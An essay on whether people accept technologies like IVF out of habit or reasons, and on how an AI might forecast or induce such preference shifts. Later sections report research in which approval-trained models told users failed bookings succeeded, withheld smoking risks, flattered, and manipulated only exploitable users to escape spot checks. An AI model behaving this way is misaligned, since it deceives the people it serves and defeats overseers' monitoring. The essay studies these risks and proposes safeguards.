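An opponent could say that the treatment is a gamble. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty favors the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, and that more intelligent people might be better at handling other dangers, such as pandemics. They also think someone who would let the average rise at the fourth stage has already accepted the risks of a more intelligent population.

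This reply is less convincing for a real treatment than for an imaginary one. By the fourth stage, people have lived with the treatment's effects for years and would probably know most of its side effects. They also took it to offset brain damage, which made some risk worth accepting. Bostrom and Ord rule out this difference by assuming that the treatment is safe, but nobody could assume that about a new treatment.

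People at the fourth stage would also have gotten used to the treatment. Bostrom and Ord allow that this familiarity might spare people some discomfort, but doubt that the effect would be large enough to justify opposing enhancement.

A follower of G. A. Cohen could appeal to the value of what already exists. If our present abilities have that value, we have some reason neither to lower nor to raise them, which explains the supposed coincidence. But then we should also have some reason to keep the average at 100 when the poison disappears, and few people would feel that we do. Cohen's follower could reply that people who recover from a poison are getting their own abilities back. That may be a real difference, though by then the treatment has changed those abilities too.

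The tests compare only consequences, so they don't apply to the view that redesigning human beings is wrong whatever the results. They also don't always favor change. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller would probably bring no net benefit, since buildings and clothes suit our present heights. They think the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass, because he seems to believe parents already have too much control over what their children are like. But they say the President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired, owed readers an explanation for worrying about much longer lives while not wanting shorter ones.

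Clarke (2016) argues that the Reversal Test applies to fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognize, and that they missed a way to meet its challenge. The history of IVF shows one limit. In 1969 no child conceived outside the body had been born, so no one could ask an opponent whether there should be fewer. Preferring the lowest possible number also gives much less reason to suspect status quo bias than preferring a number in the middle. The test therefore barely applies to the first use of a technology.

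It works better on practices that people have already accepted. Suppose a clinic usually creates ten embryos per patient, and a woman is comfortable with ten but would object to five or fifteen. She may have a good explanation, such as that five gives too small a chance of a birth and fifteen leaves too many embryos to discard. If she has no explanation, she may be comfortable with ten only because that is what clinics do.

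### What debunking can and cannot remove

A successful debunking argument takes away one support for a verdict. Kahane stresses that it can't show that the verdict is false or that the opposite verdict is justified. If the man's acceptance of IVF came only from habit, IVF may still be acceptable, and he could find that out by reading about the health of children conceived through it and considering the objections.

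An origin in habit also weakens any appeal to how many people hold a view. Kahane discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that if we would all have an attitude even if it weren't justified, the fact that we all have it is no reason to think it justified. If habituation alone explained why 82 percent of Americans call IVF morally acceptable, that figure would be no evidence either way about whether they are right.

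Learning that a moral view came from habit matters most when a person has no other reasons for it. Someone who discovers that habit produced her view of IVF can turn to evidence about children and parents. Someone whose view of embryos depends entirely on how she feels about discarding one, whether with horror or indifference, has much less to turn to. She may have to suspend judgment until she finds an argument.

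The premise that habit caused the verdict is usually the weak point, because having plenty of time to get used to something doesn't show that habituation explains a person's particular verdict on it. Habituation can't explain why most Americans favored IVF within two weeks of the first birth. It better explains why a young Catholic who has never heard an argument about contraception sees nothing wrong with it, though she may also have reasons of her own.

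Habituation could also explain part of a verdict. Suppose a man's condemnation of a practice has fallen from 80 to 40 on a 100-point scale. The largest effect of repetition in the experiments compared earlier was about 3 points, less than a tenth of that fall. Everyday contact may have a larger effect, but a critic would have to show that. If habit explains only some of the change, Kahane's discussion suggests that the man should become somewhat less confident in his current verdict, in proportion to habit's influence, but needn't abandon it.

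Reasons might explain the rest of the fall. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares ethics with mathematics, where a purely causal history of how a competent mathematician came to believe a theorem would be misleading if it left out her grasp of the proof. If people sometimes accept a technology because they see that an objection to it fails, a history that mentions only their exposure to the technology is misleading in the same way.

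### Finding reasons afterward

A verdict can start in habit and gain its justification later. A woman who grew up with IVF may accept it without thinking, then study the arguments and conclude that she was right. If she now accepts IVF because of those arguments, the origin of her verdict no longer discredits it. Kahane calls this post hoc justification and distinguishes it from post hoc rationalization, in which the influence that produced the verdict also shapes the reasons a person gives for it.

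Both women would give a pollster the same articulate answer. But if the arguments had gone the other way, a woman who had really justified her verdict would have given it up, whereas one who was rationalizing would have found other arguments. She is more likely to have justified it if reflection has led her to reject something she used to accept, for example if she still accepts IVF but now objects to creating more embryos than a patient needs. Concluding that every practice she was used to is fine suggests that she is rationalizing.

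Reflection can also extend a habit without justifying it. Kahane imagines a man who feels compelled to count the blades of grass in his backyard. A critic tells him that his backyard isn't special and that, to be consistent, he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, consistency only gives him more pointless work. People reason similarly when they argue that a new reproductive technique must be acceptable because it differs little from IVF. If they accept IVF only out of habit, this argument gives them no better reason to accept the new technique.

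One way to check for rationalization is to have people with opposite habits consider the same arguments. If people who began with revulsion and people who began at ease come to agree, their starting points can't explain the agreement, although a shared interest might. Most of the theologians on the pope's birth control commission rejected a ban that their church had long taught them to accept, so even if they were mistaken, they were not just approving of what they were used to.

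## What an AI could infer about what people would come to endorse

A person can check whether habit produced one of her moral judgments. An AI system that makes decisions for many people may have to estimate what they would conclude if they all did the same. Suppose a hospital asks such a system to draft a policy on artificial wombs. Few patients have thought about them, so there is no settled opinion to follow. The system could rely on their first reactions, but these may change. Patients may soon want a treatment that repels them now, or come to condemn one they now accept, as Americans came to condemn smoking in restaurants.

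### What people would want if they knew more

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an answer to this problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He describes a man named Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, yet in another sense he wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting Fred's volition.

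Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity as a whole would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. The AI would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree. A strong and consistent wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent, so the procedure is not a majority vote.

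An extrapolation of what a person would want can go wrong in several ways. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where nobody can predict what she would want, and "muddle" for cases where her wishes contradict one another. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. The distance is short if she opposes IVF because she fears birth defects, and would stop worrying after seeing the children's health records. It is greater if she would accept the disposal of embryos only after years of studying philosophy. It is greatest for conclusions she would find incomprehensible today.

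It is unclear whether the extrapolation should include getting used to things. Yudkowsky wanted it to cover everything that changes our choices, which would include habituation. But he also wanted it to count only the parts of a person that she would want counted. Someone who thinks familiarity is a bad reason to accept a practice would presumably want its influence left out, so the AI would have to predict what she would think without it. That would require knowing how much of her acceptance comes from familiarity.

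Yudkowsky was tentative about all this, and wrote that he might scrap the idea within a year.

### Full-information accounts and their critics

Philosophers had already proposed something similar for individuals. Full-information accounts hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she fully understood her options. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who thought the better of two options was the one preferred by people fully acquainted with both. Sobel lists Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Richard Brandt among those who developed or endorsed it. These accounts concern a person's own good, so applying them to judgments about right and wrong extends them.

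In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt called a desire rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for bringing the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter, objects that he confuses conditioning with reasoning. For example, a man who dislikes the idea of IVF might picture healthy IVF children every evening for a month. His aversion could fade because the children's health addresses his fear, or because the picture has become familiar. Brandt's procedure would not distinguish between these causes.

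Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, an online reconstruction of his argument, presents the problem as a series of choices. To compare two possible lives, a fully informed person would have to know what each is like. If she hasn't lived them, she may lack knowledge that only experience can give. If she lives them in turn and remembers each one, her memories change what the later lives are like. A woman who has raised a child can't then experience childlessness as someone who never had a child would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may give different verdicts at different times, and nothing settles which counts.

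Murphy (1999) quotes a related worry of Sobel's, that the limitations that full information removes help shape how we value things. The informed woman might differ so much from the actual one that the informed woman's preferences would have little authority over the actual woman.

These objections count most against a theory that needs an exact ranking of every possible life, but an AI could leave close cases undecided. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* argues that if some informed versions of a person prefer one life and some prefer another, the two lives may be incomparable, just as there doesn't have to be an exact point at which a man becomes bald. People can also learn whether IVF children are healthy without experiencing many different lives.

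Deciding how much information to include is also hard. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, liked that such theories make a person's good depend on something in herself. But according to *Against utilitarianism*, he objected that learning enough would take lifetimes, and that counting only the science of a person's own time would make her good depend implausibly on when she lived. An AI limited to what was known in 1978 could have predicted that people would want more testing of IVF, but not how they would react to the results.

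The philosopher David Enoch asked why informed desires should matter more than actual ones. Charging a watch's battery makes sense, he argued, because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be right. Likewise, he saw no reason to correct a person's desires if they determine what is good for her. Sobel replied that information gives her a more accurate idea of what she is choosing, much as tasters clear their palates before comparing ice creams. This reply works well for ice cream and perhaps for fertility treatment, but less well for the moral status of an embryo, because people who disagree about that may understand exactly what happens in the clinic.

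### Two forecasts from 1978

In Harris's 1978 survey, 68 percent of American women with an opinion accepted IVF and 53 percent accepted embryo disposal. Two forecasters trying to predict the figures for 2024 could reach very different answers if they used different methods.

One of them fits a curve to past approval. His only earlier figure for IVF is from the 1969 Harris poll, in which more than half of Americans objected, so he assumes that 45 percent accepted it then. On that assumption, the odds of acceptance would have risen from 0.82 to 2.17 (52 percent in favor against 24 percent opposed) in nine years, a factor of about 2.6. If they kept growing at that rate for another 46 years, acceptance would pass 99 percent. He has no earlier figure for disposal, so he uses the IVF growth rate and again predicts over 99 percent.

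The other asks which objections evidence could answer. Of the women who disapproved of IVF, 47 percent called it unnatural and 30 percent gave moral or religious reasons. Healthy births don't answer either objection, so these women would go on objecting. They make up about 18 percent of all women if nobody gave both reasons, and 11 percent if everyone who gave a moral or religious reason also called IVF unnatural. She assumes that healthy births win over everyone else, including all the undecided, and predicts that 82 to 89 percent of women will accept IVF. She predicts no change in the objection to discarding embryos, because healthy births don't answer it.

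| Acceptance among people with an opinion | 1978 | Curve's forecast for 2024 | Forecast from objections | Gallup, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF | 68% | over 99% | 82–89% | 89% |
| Discarding embryos | 53% | over 99% | 53% | 53% |

A gentler curve would still forecast too much acceptance of disposal. Suppose the first forecaster had known that the odds of accepting IVF would rise from 2.17 to 8.2, a factor of 3.8. Applying that factor to the odds for disposal gives a forecast of 81 percent, still 28 points too high.

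This one example, chosen in hindsight, proves little. Picking the right objections is easy when you already know which ones lasted. In 1978 a forecaster could reasonably have expected clinics to stop creating spare embryos, or Robert Edwards's argument about the intrauterine device to win people over. The exact match for disposal is also partly luck, and a forecaster who always predicted no change would have done just as well there.

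The second forecaster would have done badly in other cases. Nobody produced new evidence against the pope's premises between 1963 and 1974, yet Catholic approval of contraception rose steeply. Based on safety reviews, she would have predicted that Americans would worry less about GM food after 2016, but they worried more. She would also have needed to foresee how views of lesbians would change in order to predict who Australians would allow to use donor sperm. For a fair comparison of the two methods, forecasters would publish predictions now for several technologies, with the exact survey questions, and wait for the answers.

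### Three things a system might predict

Even a perfect poll forecast would not tell the hospital's AI what patients would endorse. It could be trying to predict any of three things:

- **Future acceptance** is what people will in fact tell a pollster. It includes the effects of advertising, new laws, self-interest and older people dying.
- **Acceptance after exposure** is what people would say if they encountered the practice many times but learned nothing new about it.
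- **Endorsement** is the verdict they would still hold after reflection.

Poll results can't distinguish among these, even if pollsters ask the same question every year for decades. For example, two imaginary towns could have identical poll results on artificial wombs.

| | Accept, first poll | Accept, twenty years later | First group after exposure alone | First group after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
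| Town A | 40% | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Town B | 40% | 70% | 40% | 70% |

In Town A, opinion of artificial wombs changed because people got used to them, and careful thought would not have changed it. In Town B, opinion changed because people learned that the babies were healthy, and exposure alone would have had no effect. The two polls gave the same results in both towns, so a program trained only on them must make the same forecast for both. More polls of the same kind would not help, because the towns differ only in what would have happened under conditions that never occurred.

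Which of the three matters depends on the purpose. A manufacturer planning how many artificial wombs to build needs to predict future acceptance. An AI meant to act as patients would wish on reflection needs to predict endorsement, and can use acceptance after exposure to estimate how much of a rise in acceptance to discount as an effect of familiarity.

### Data that could tell them apart

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, come closest to measuring endorsement. Organizers survey a random sample of the public and give participants balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question experts with opposing views, and take the same survey again. A control group that does not deliberate shows how far opinion would have moved anyway.

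Discussing artificial wombs for a weekend also makes people more familiar with them, so a change in their views could come from familiarity rather than from the arguments. To separate these effects, organizers could have another group spend the same time on films and conversations about artificial wombs that contain no new facts or arguments. They could also tell participants about the moral repetition effect, since endorsing a verdict requires knowing how one came to it. Even then, a confident speaker can sway a small group, and whoever writes the briefing decides which arguments people hear.

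Panels, in which researchers interview the same people every year or two, would show who changes and when. If a woman drops her objection within months of a reassuring study that she can describe, she was probably responding to evidence. If she softens gradually without being able to say anything new about the subject, habit is more likely. Panels would also distinguish people changing their minds from younger cohorts replacing older ones, without statistical modeling. Their weakness is that researchers don't randomly assign people's experiences, so possible causes can occur together. A woman whose sister has an IVF child gets information, exposure and a personal interest at the same time.

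Experiments can vary information and exposure separately:

| | Little exposure | Repeated exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No new facts | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Relevant facts | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing groups 1 and 2 gives the effect of exposure, and comparing groups 1 and 3 gives the effect of information. Group 4 shows whether the two together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The text-message experiment on corporate wrongdoing varied exposure in this way but did not vary the evidence. Researchers could also include evidence against a practice, since people who follow reasons should become more critical of the practice when they see it.

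Such an experiment might have to be large. If each person gave one rating and the ratings had the 28-point spread estimated earlier, the experiment would need about 6,300 people with little exposure and as many with repeated exposure to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1.4-point effect. For a 5-point effect, about 500 in each group would be enough. Asking each person about many practices would reduce these numbers.

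### Learning from centuries of moral change

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to teach AI systems how moral views change over time, because they worried that language models trained on present-day preferences would entrench present-day mistakes. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and used it to train 18 language models, two to represent the people of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. To compare the models' values, they asked the models thousands of moral questions and summarized the answers along 19 dimensions.

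One of their tests gives a system the preferences of each century in turn and scores it higher the closer its values are to those of later centuries. The simplest method retrains the system on the latest preferences. Another uses a label of +1 or −1 to record which of two possible answers each century's model prefers, then extends the sequence of labels into the future as a polynomial. If the label went from −1 to +1, a straight-line extrapolation would put the next one at +3, an even stronger preference.

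Extrapolation did not clearly help. Qiu and colleagues tried each method with two standard ways of training a model on preferences. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best extrapolation scored 29.5, while following the latest preferences scored at most 23.3. With direct preference optimization, following the latest preferences scored 31.7, the highest of all, and the best extrapolation scored 31.3. They called the results exploratory and "far from conclusive".

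The extrapolating method resembles the forecaster with the curve because it projects preferences forward without representing anyone's reasons for them. The test also treats closeness to later values as progress. The researchers say they made no assumption about the direction of progress, but a system would score just as well for predicting a change that came entirely from habit, so the test measures future acceptance rather than endorsement. They mention a different approach, in which AI systems would help people with moral philosophy, which would be closer to asking which objections can be answered.

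The historical models may be poor substitutes for historical people. Nearly all the documents they were trained on were in English, and for most of these centuries few people could write. Qiu and colleagues report that the models had only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. The models also cover nine centuries with only one point in time for each, which is far too coarse to track changes that take a generation.

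In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied the feedback between language models and their users. They found that after new versions of GPT models were released, what people wrote to the models suddenly became less diverse and stayed that way.

To test whether a language model can predict shifts in present-day opinion, researchers would have to use a model whose training data ended before the survey. The training data of a model trained on text from 2025 may include Gallup's 2024 result for IVF, so the model could get the answer right by repeating it. Researchers would also have to compare the model with simple rules, such as predicting no change. They should include questions on which opinion reversed or stalled, because a model that had learned only that acceptance usually grows would do well on IVF and badly on embryo disposal. Even a model that passed these tests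 would have been shown only to predict what people will say.

### Whether to extrapolate at all

An AI that claims to know what people would think after reflection could use that claim to overrule them. Yudkowsky saw this danger among humans and wrote that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because we predict badly and are too eager to run other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision stands. Early AI systems that predict badly seem to call for the same precautions, though Yudkowsky thought an AI would need different ones.

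Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, gives a different reason for doubt. She argues that humans change their moral views partly through surprise, as when meeting a stranger upsets a settled way of seeing things. She thinks only creatures with deep habits can be surprised in this way, because a habit involves the body and can be painful to break. A machine that revised its values by calculation alone would therefore develop differently, and people might eventually find its moral outlook unintelligible. She also fears that people who leave moral questions to machines will lose the ability to question their own practices.

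Her first argument is strongest against machines that develop their own morality. An AI could model human surprise without feeling it, but it would need data on such encounters, and centuries of books and legal texts may be a poor source. Her second argument applies even if the forecast is perfect. Patients who accept whatever conclusion the system predicts for them may stop doing the reflection it was supposed to predict.

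The main reply to these objections is that a system can't avoid the problem by refusing to extrapolate. If it follows current opinion, it treats first reactions as final. In 1969 that would have meant accepting most Americans' rejection of IVF, nine years before a majority favored it. If it waits for opinion to settle, infertile couples go without children in the meantime.

A system could instead use its predictions to raise questions. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that the desires a person's fully informed self could reasonably want her to have are limited by what that self could reliably convey to her. By the same reasoning, a system that expects patients to accept artificial wombs once they have seen certain evidence should show them that evidence. If they still object, the prediction was wrong, or at least premature.

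Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should be slow to act on a prediction that people would say yes and quick to heed a prediction that they would say no, though he later doubted that this rule belonged in the AI's starting design. Suppose a clinic's system predicts that a patient will regret having her embryos discarded. It should ask her again before the clinic does anything, because she can't get them back. A prediction that she will come to accept disposal is no reason to discard them now.

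If applied carelessly, the rule would favor the status quo. Most new technologies meet some early revulsion, and a system that counted this as a "no" would have delayed IVF. But Yudkowsky meant the objections of people who know more than we do, and most of the women who disapproved of IVF in 1978 did so before anyone knew how the children would turn out. To apply his rule, a system has to distinguish first reactions from considered ones, which requires knowing what people would endorse.

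## AI systems that could produce the acceptance they predict

A hospital's AI system that forecasts whether patients will accept artificial wombs may also answer their questions and send them messages. It can then influence what they think of artificial wombs and so help make its forecast come true. An induced preference shift occurs when a system changes what the people it serves want or approve of, whether or not anyone intends it to. If the hospital trains the system to raise patients' approval, the training will favor whatever raises approval, which can include changing what patients want or approve of.

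### Why changing a patient can score higher than serving her

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem mathematically. At each step *t* the system takes an action *a*ₜ, and the person rates it by her standard at that moment, θₜ. The standard includes anything that affects her rating, such as her beliefs and mood as well as her values. Leaving out chance and changes in the outside world, her next standard depends on her current one and on what the system just did:

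θₜ₊₁ = *f*(θₜ, *a*ₜ)

The system's score is the sum of her ratings, each by the standard she holds at the time:

*R*(*a*₁, θ₁) + *R*(*a*₂, θ₂) + …

The first action affects the score twice, through its own rating and through the standard she will use for the next one.

Suppose the system twice contacts a woman who is planning a pregnancy. Each time, it can send either the hospital's usual leaflet or a message promoting artificial wombs, and she rates what she receives out of 10.

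| | Leaflet | Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Her original standard | 6 | 4 |
| Her standard after one promotion | 3 | 10 |

Sending the leaflet twice scores 6 + 6 = 12, while promoting artificial wombs twice scores 4 + 10 = 14. A system that maximizes total approval will therefore promote artificial wombs twice, although by her original standard the two promotions score only 4 + 4 = 8.

Changing a person's preferences can lower a system's total reward over a few steps but raise it over more. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man who hates them. He rates the first one −100, but it converts him, and he rates each later one 100. Leaving him alone gives a reward of 10 at each step. Over two steps, converting him gives a total of 0, and leaving him alone gives 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30.

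The ratings don't show how the system changed anyone's mind. The promotional message could contain sound medical studies or be a slogan that the woman gets used to. Carroll and colleagues make this point with a second story that has exactly the same numbers. A woman dislikes an AI trainer's nudges to exercise when she is tired, but once she is energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories, yet no rule based only on the ratings can tell the two apart.

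### Whose standard should count

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring a system when people's standards can change. The table applies them to the woman planning a pregnancy. It assumes that she would have received the leaflet anyway, and that her standard would not have changed without the system.

| Standard used | Leaflet twice | Promotion twice | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
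| The one she holds at each moment | 12 | 14 | Can reward changing her |
| The one she ends up with | 12 | 20 | Ignores what she thought beforehand |
| The one she started with | 12 | 8 | Can hold her to views she has outgrown |
| The ones she would have held without the system | 12 | 8 | Gives no credit for helping her improve on them |
| The one she holds at each moment, with all influence on it forbidden | 12 | Forbidden | May leave the system able to do very little |
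| The one she holds now, looking one step ahead | 6 at first | 4 at first | Misses later harm, and some influence pays off at once |
| One that the designers consider correct | 12 or 6 | 8 or 20 | Somebody has to choose it |
| All the standards she could come to hold, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Allowed | Forbidden | Often allows only inaction |

The first two rows matter most in practice. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to the first row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They compare the usual way of training chatbots, which relies on human ratings, to the second row, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

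Using the woman's original standard can also fail her. If she later changes her mind for good reasons, the system will keep serving the view she has given up. The system may even push her away from her original standard. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he becomes.

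They place Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition in the seventh row because it relies on a single privileged standard. A designer who knew what the woman would endorse could use that knowledge, but the hospital's original problem was finding out what she would endorse.

### What conversations with AI do to opinion

These incentives matter more if AI systems can change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue and rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Appealing to participants' own moral values worked less well than simply telling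 the model to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than a point.

The same experiments included systems the researchers had built to persuade people. One method generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would shift the person most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models. The replies also contained more factual claims, and methods that made models more persuasive generally made their claims less accurate.

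Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), a team with several of the same members, compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues and prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Among people who had opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group.

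AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching.

These results leave it unclear whether people whose opinions change in response to information are following reasons. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. They may have been weighing what they took to be evidence, or treating a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, and the experiments can't separate these explanations. If false claims would have changed a patient's opinion just as much, her new opinion is poor evidence of what she would endorse.

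Conversation can also correct mistakes. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) cites research in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. A lead author from that research has since found, with colleagues, that language models can also persuade people to adopt such theories.

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of it remained after a month. Participants in the comparison with debaters were contacted again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. But fading would not lower the score of a system that the hospital rates on how patients feel right after a conversation. People may also talk with a chatbot every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues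 note that nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

The immediate effect is about four times the largest effect of repetition on moral judgments in the experiments described earlier (3.1 points). The comparison is loose, because one scale measured agreement with policies and the other measured how wrong people judged acts to be. Still, it suggests that a system could increase approval more by supplying claims than by repeating itself.

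### Assistants that suggest what to write

AI can also influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided. Others had an AI assistant, set by the researchers to favor one side, that suggested how to continue their sentences. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and were also more likely to report the same opinion in a survey afterward.

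In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and her colleagues extended this work with two experiments involving 2,582 people. The topics in the second experiment included genetically modified organisms. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the researchers had measured participants' attitudes weeks earlier, so they could see how individuals changed. Attitudes moved almost half a point on a five-point scale toward the assistant's position, even among people who used none of its suggestions, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Most participants did not notice the bias, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*.

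It is unclear how the assistants changed people's opinions. Jakesch and colleagues compare the influence to a default effect, because an assistant makes some opinions easier to express than others. But ease of writing can't be the whole explanation if people who ignored the suggestions also changed their opinions. Some people may have learned something from the arguments in the suggestions, and seeing suggestions repeatedly may also have contributed. Both teams measured attitudes after the writing task, so their results don't show how long the change lasts.

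An assistant can also make it harder to find out what people think. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI-generated version. They preferred the AI version in 63 percent of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words did. Some may have been right, since a good editor can help a writer say what she means. But if the hospital's system drafts a patient's statement of her views and she signs it, her signature is weak evidence that she held those views before she read the draft.

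### Training on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval teaches a system to manipulate people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they started with a small language model that already had safety training. They repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models.

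The model learned to tell users it had booked a flight when the booking had failed, because users disliked hearing about errors. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions. In a setting that closely resembles the two-step example, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the researchers had arranged for those who tried it to enjoy it and give higher ratings afterward. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to try it.

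Even when only 2 percent of simulated users would reward such behavior, the model learned to recognize them and treated everyone else properly. A hospital that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the behavior, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect it. Adding safety examples to the training helped little. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

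The users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often. A case with real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Flattery maintains or strengthens a person's existing opinion, so this was not an example of an AI persuading people to accept something they had rejected.

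People's judgments can also feed back into the systems that influence them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer 33 percent of the time when the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Using a biased AI made their own judgments more biased. They knew the AI had been trained for the task, so they may have been deferring to a supposed expert. Neither argument nor long familiarity explains why they changed their answers.

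Judging faces is very different from judging artificial wombs, but the same feedback loop could occur in a hospital. If patients come to share the system's view and the hospital then retrains it on what they say, the new data will seem to confirm that the system was right. Carroll and colleagues warn that, for this reason, regularly asking people again may not help.

### Possible safeguards

Designers could subtract points whenever a system changes people's standards. Carroll and colleagues proposed a version of this for recommender systems in 2022 and tested it in simulations. In the example of the woman planning a pregnancy, any penalty above 2 points would make the leaflet the better choice. The system would need an estimate of how her views would have developed without it, and that estimate is hard to get if everyone around her uses the same system. The penalty would also be the same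 whether a slogan or a sound study had changed her mind.

Limiting repetition would not deprive a person of reasons, because hearing the same message again provides no new ones. But it would probably achieve little. On the curve from the text-message experiment, cutting viewings from sixteen to eight would reduce the softening by only about half a point. Limiting how much a system writes in each conversation would do more, since this reduced AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points in the 2026 experiments. But it would also reduce how much good evidence a patient receives.

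The evidence on disclosure is mixed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that AI can be persuasive, in two studies with 3,208 people, and found that it gave some protection. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that in the writing experiments, explaining the assistant's bias before or after the task did not reduce its influence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite another study in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The results may differ because people can resist an opponent in a conversation more easily than a suggestion that appears in the middle of their own sentence.

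Another approach is to ask people to approve the way their standards change instead of the result. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people rate changes in their standards, although their model doesn't include this. The hospital could ask the woman in advance whether she is willing to see medical studies, hear from parents or receive daily reminders about artificial wombs. She might welcome the studies and the parents' accounts but refuse the reminders.

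Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than helping her change her diet, and she ends up happy with both her unhealthy diet and the assistant's influence on her. If her approval afterward were enough, the most effective manipulation would always count as acceptable. Asking for her approval beforehand isn't enough either, because she can't foresee every method the assistant might use, and many people don't notice influence while it is happening. The system would therefore have to keep a record of what it showed her, so that she could check later whether it had stayed within what she agreed to.

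### Whether an adviser can avoid changing minds

All these restrictions face the objection that every adviser changes minds. A doctor who explains the risks of smoking wants her patient to see cigarettes differently, and a tutor who leaves his student's beliefs unchanged has failed. A rule against influence would forbid good arguments along with bad ones. It would also favor whatever people already think, though they may think it only out of habit. The hospital's leaflet influences patients too, and someone chose what to include in it.

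This is a good objection to banning influence, but it doesn't justify rewarding a system for the opinions people end up with. A patient has some reason to trust her doctor because the doctor's pay doesn't depend on whether the patient comes to like artificial wombs. The hospital could likewise score its system on whether it gave patients accurate and balanced information, and leave their approval out of the score. Winning patients over then wouldn't raise the system's score, though someone would still have to decide what counts as balanced.

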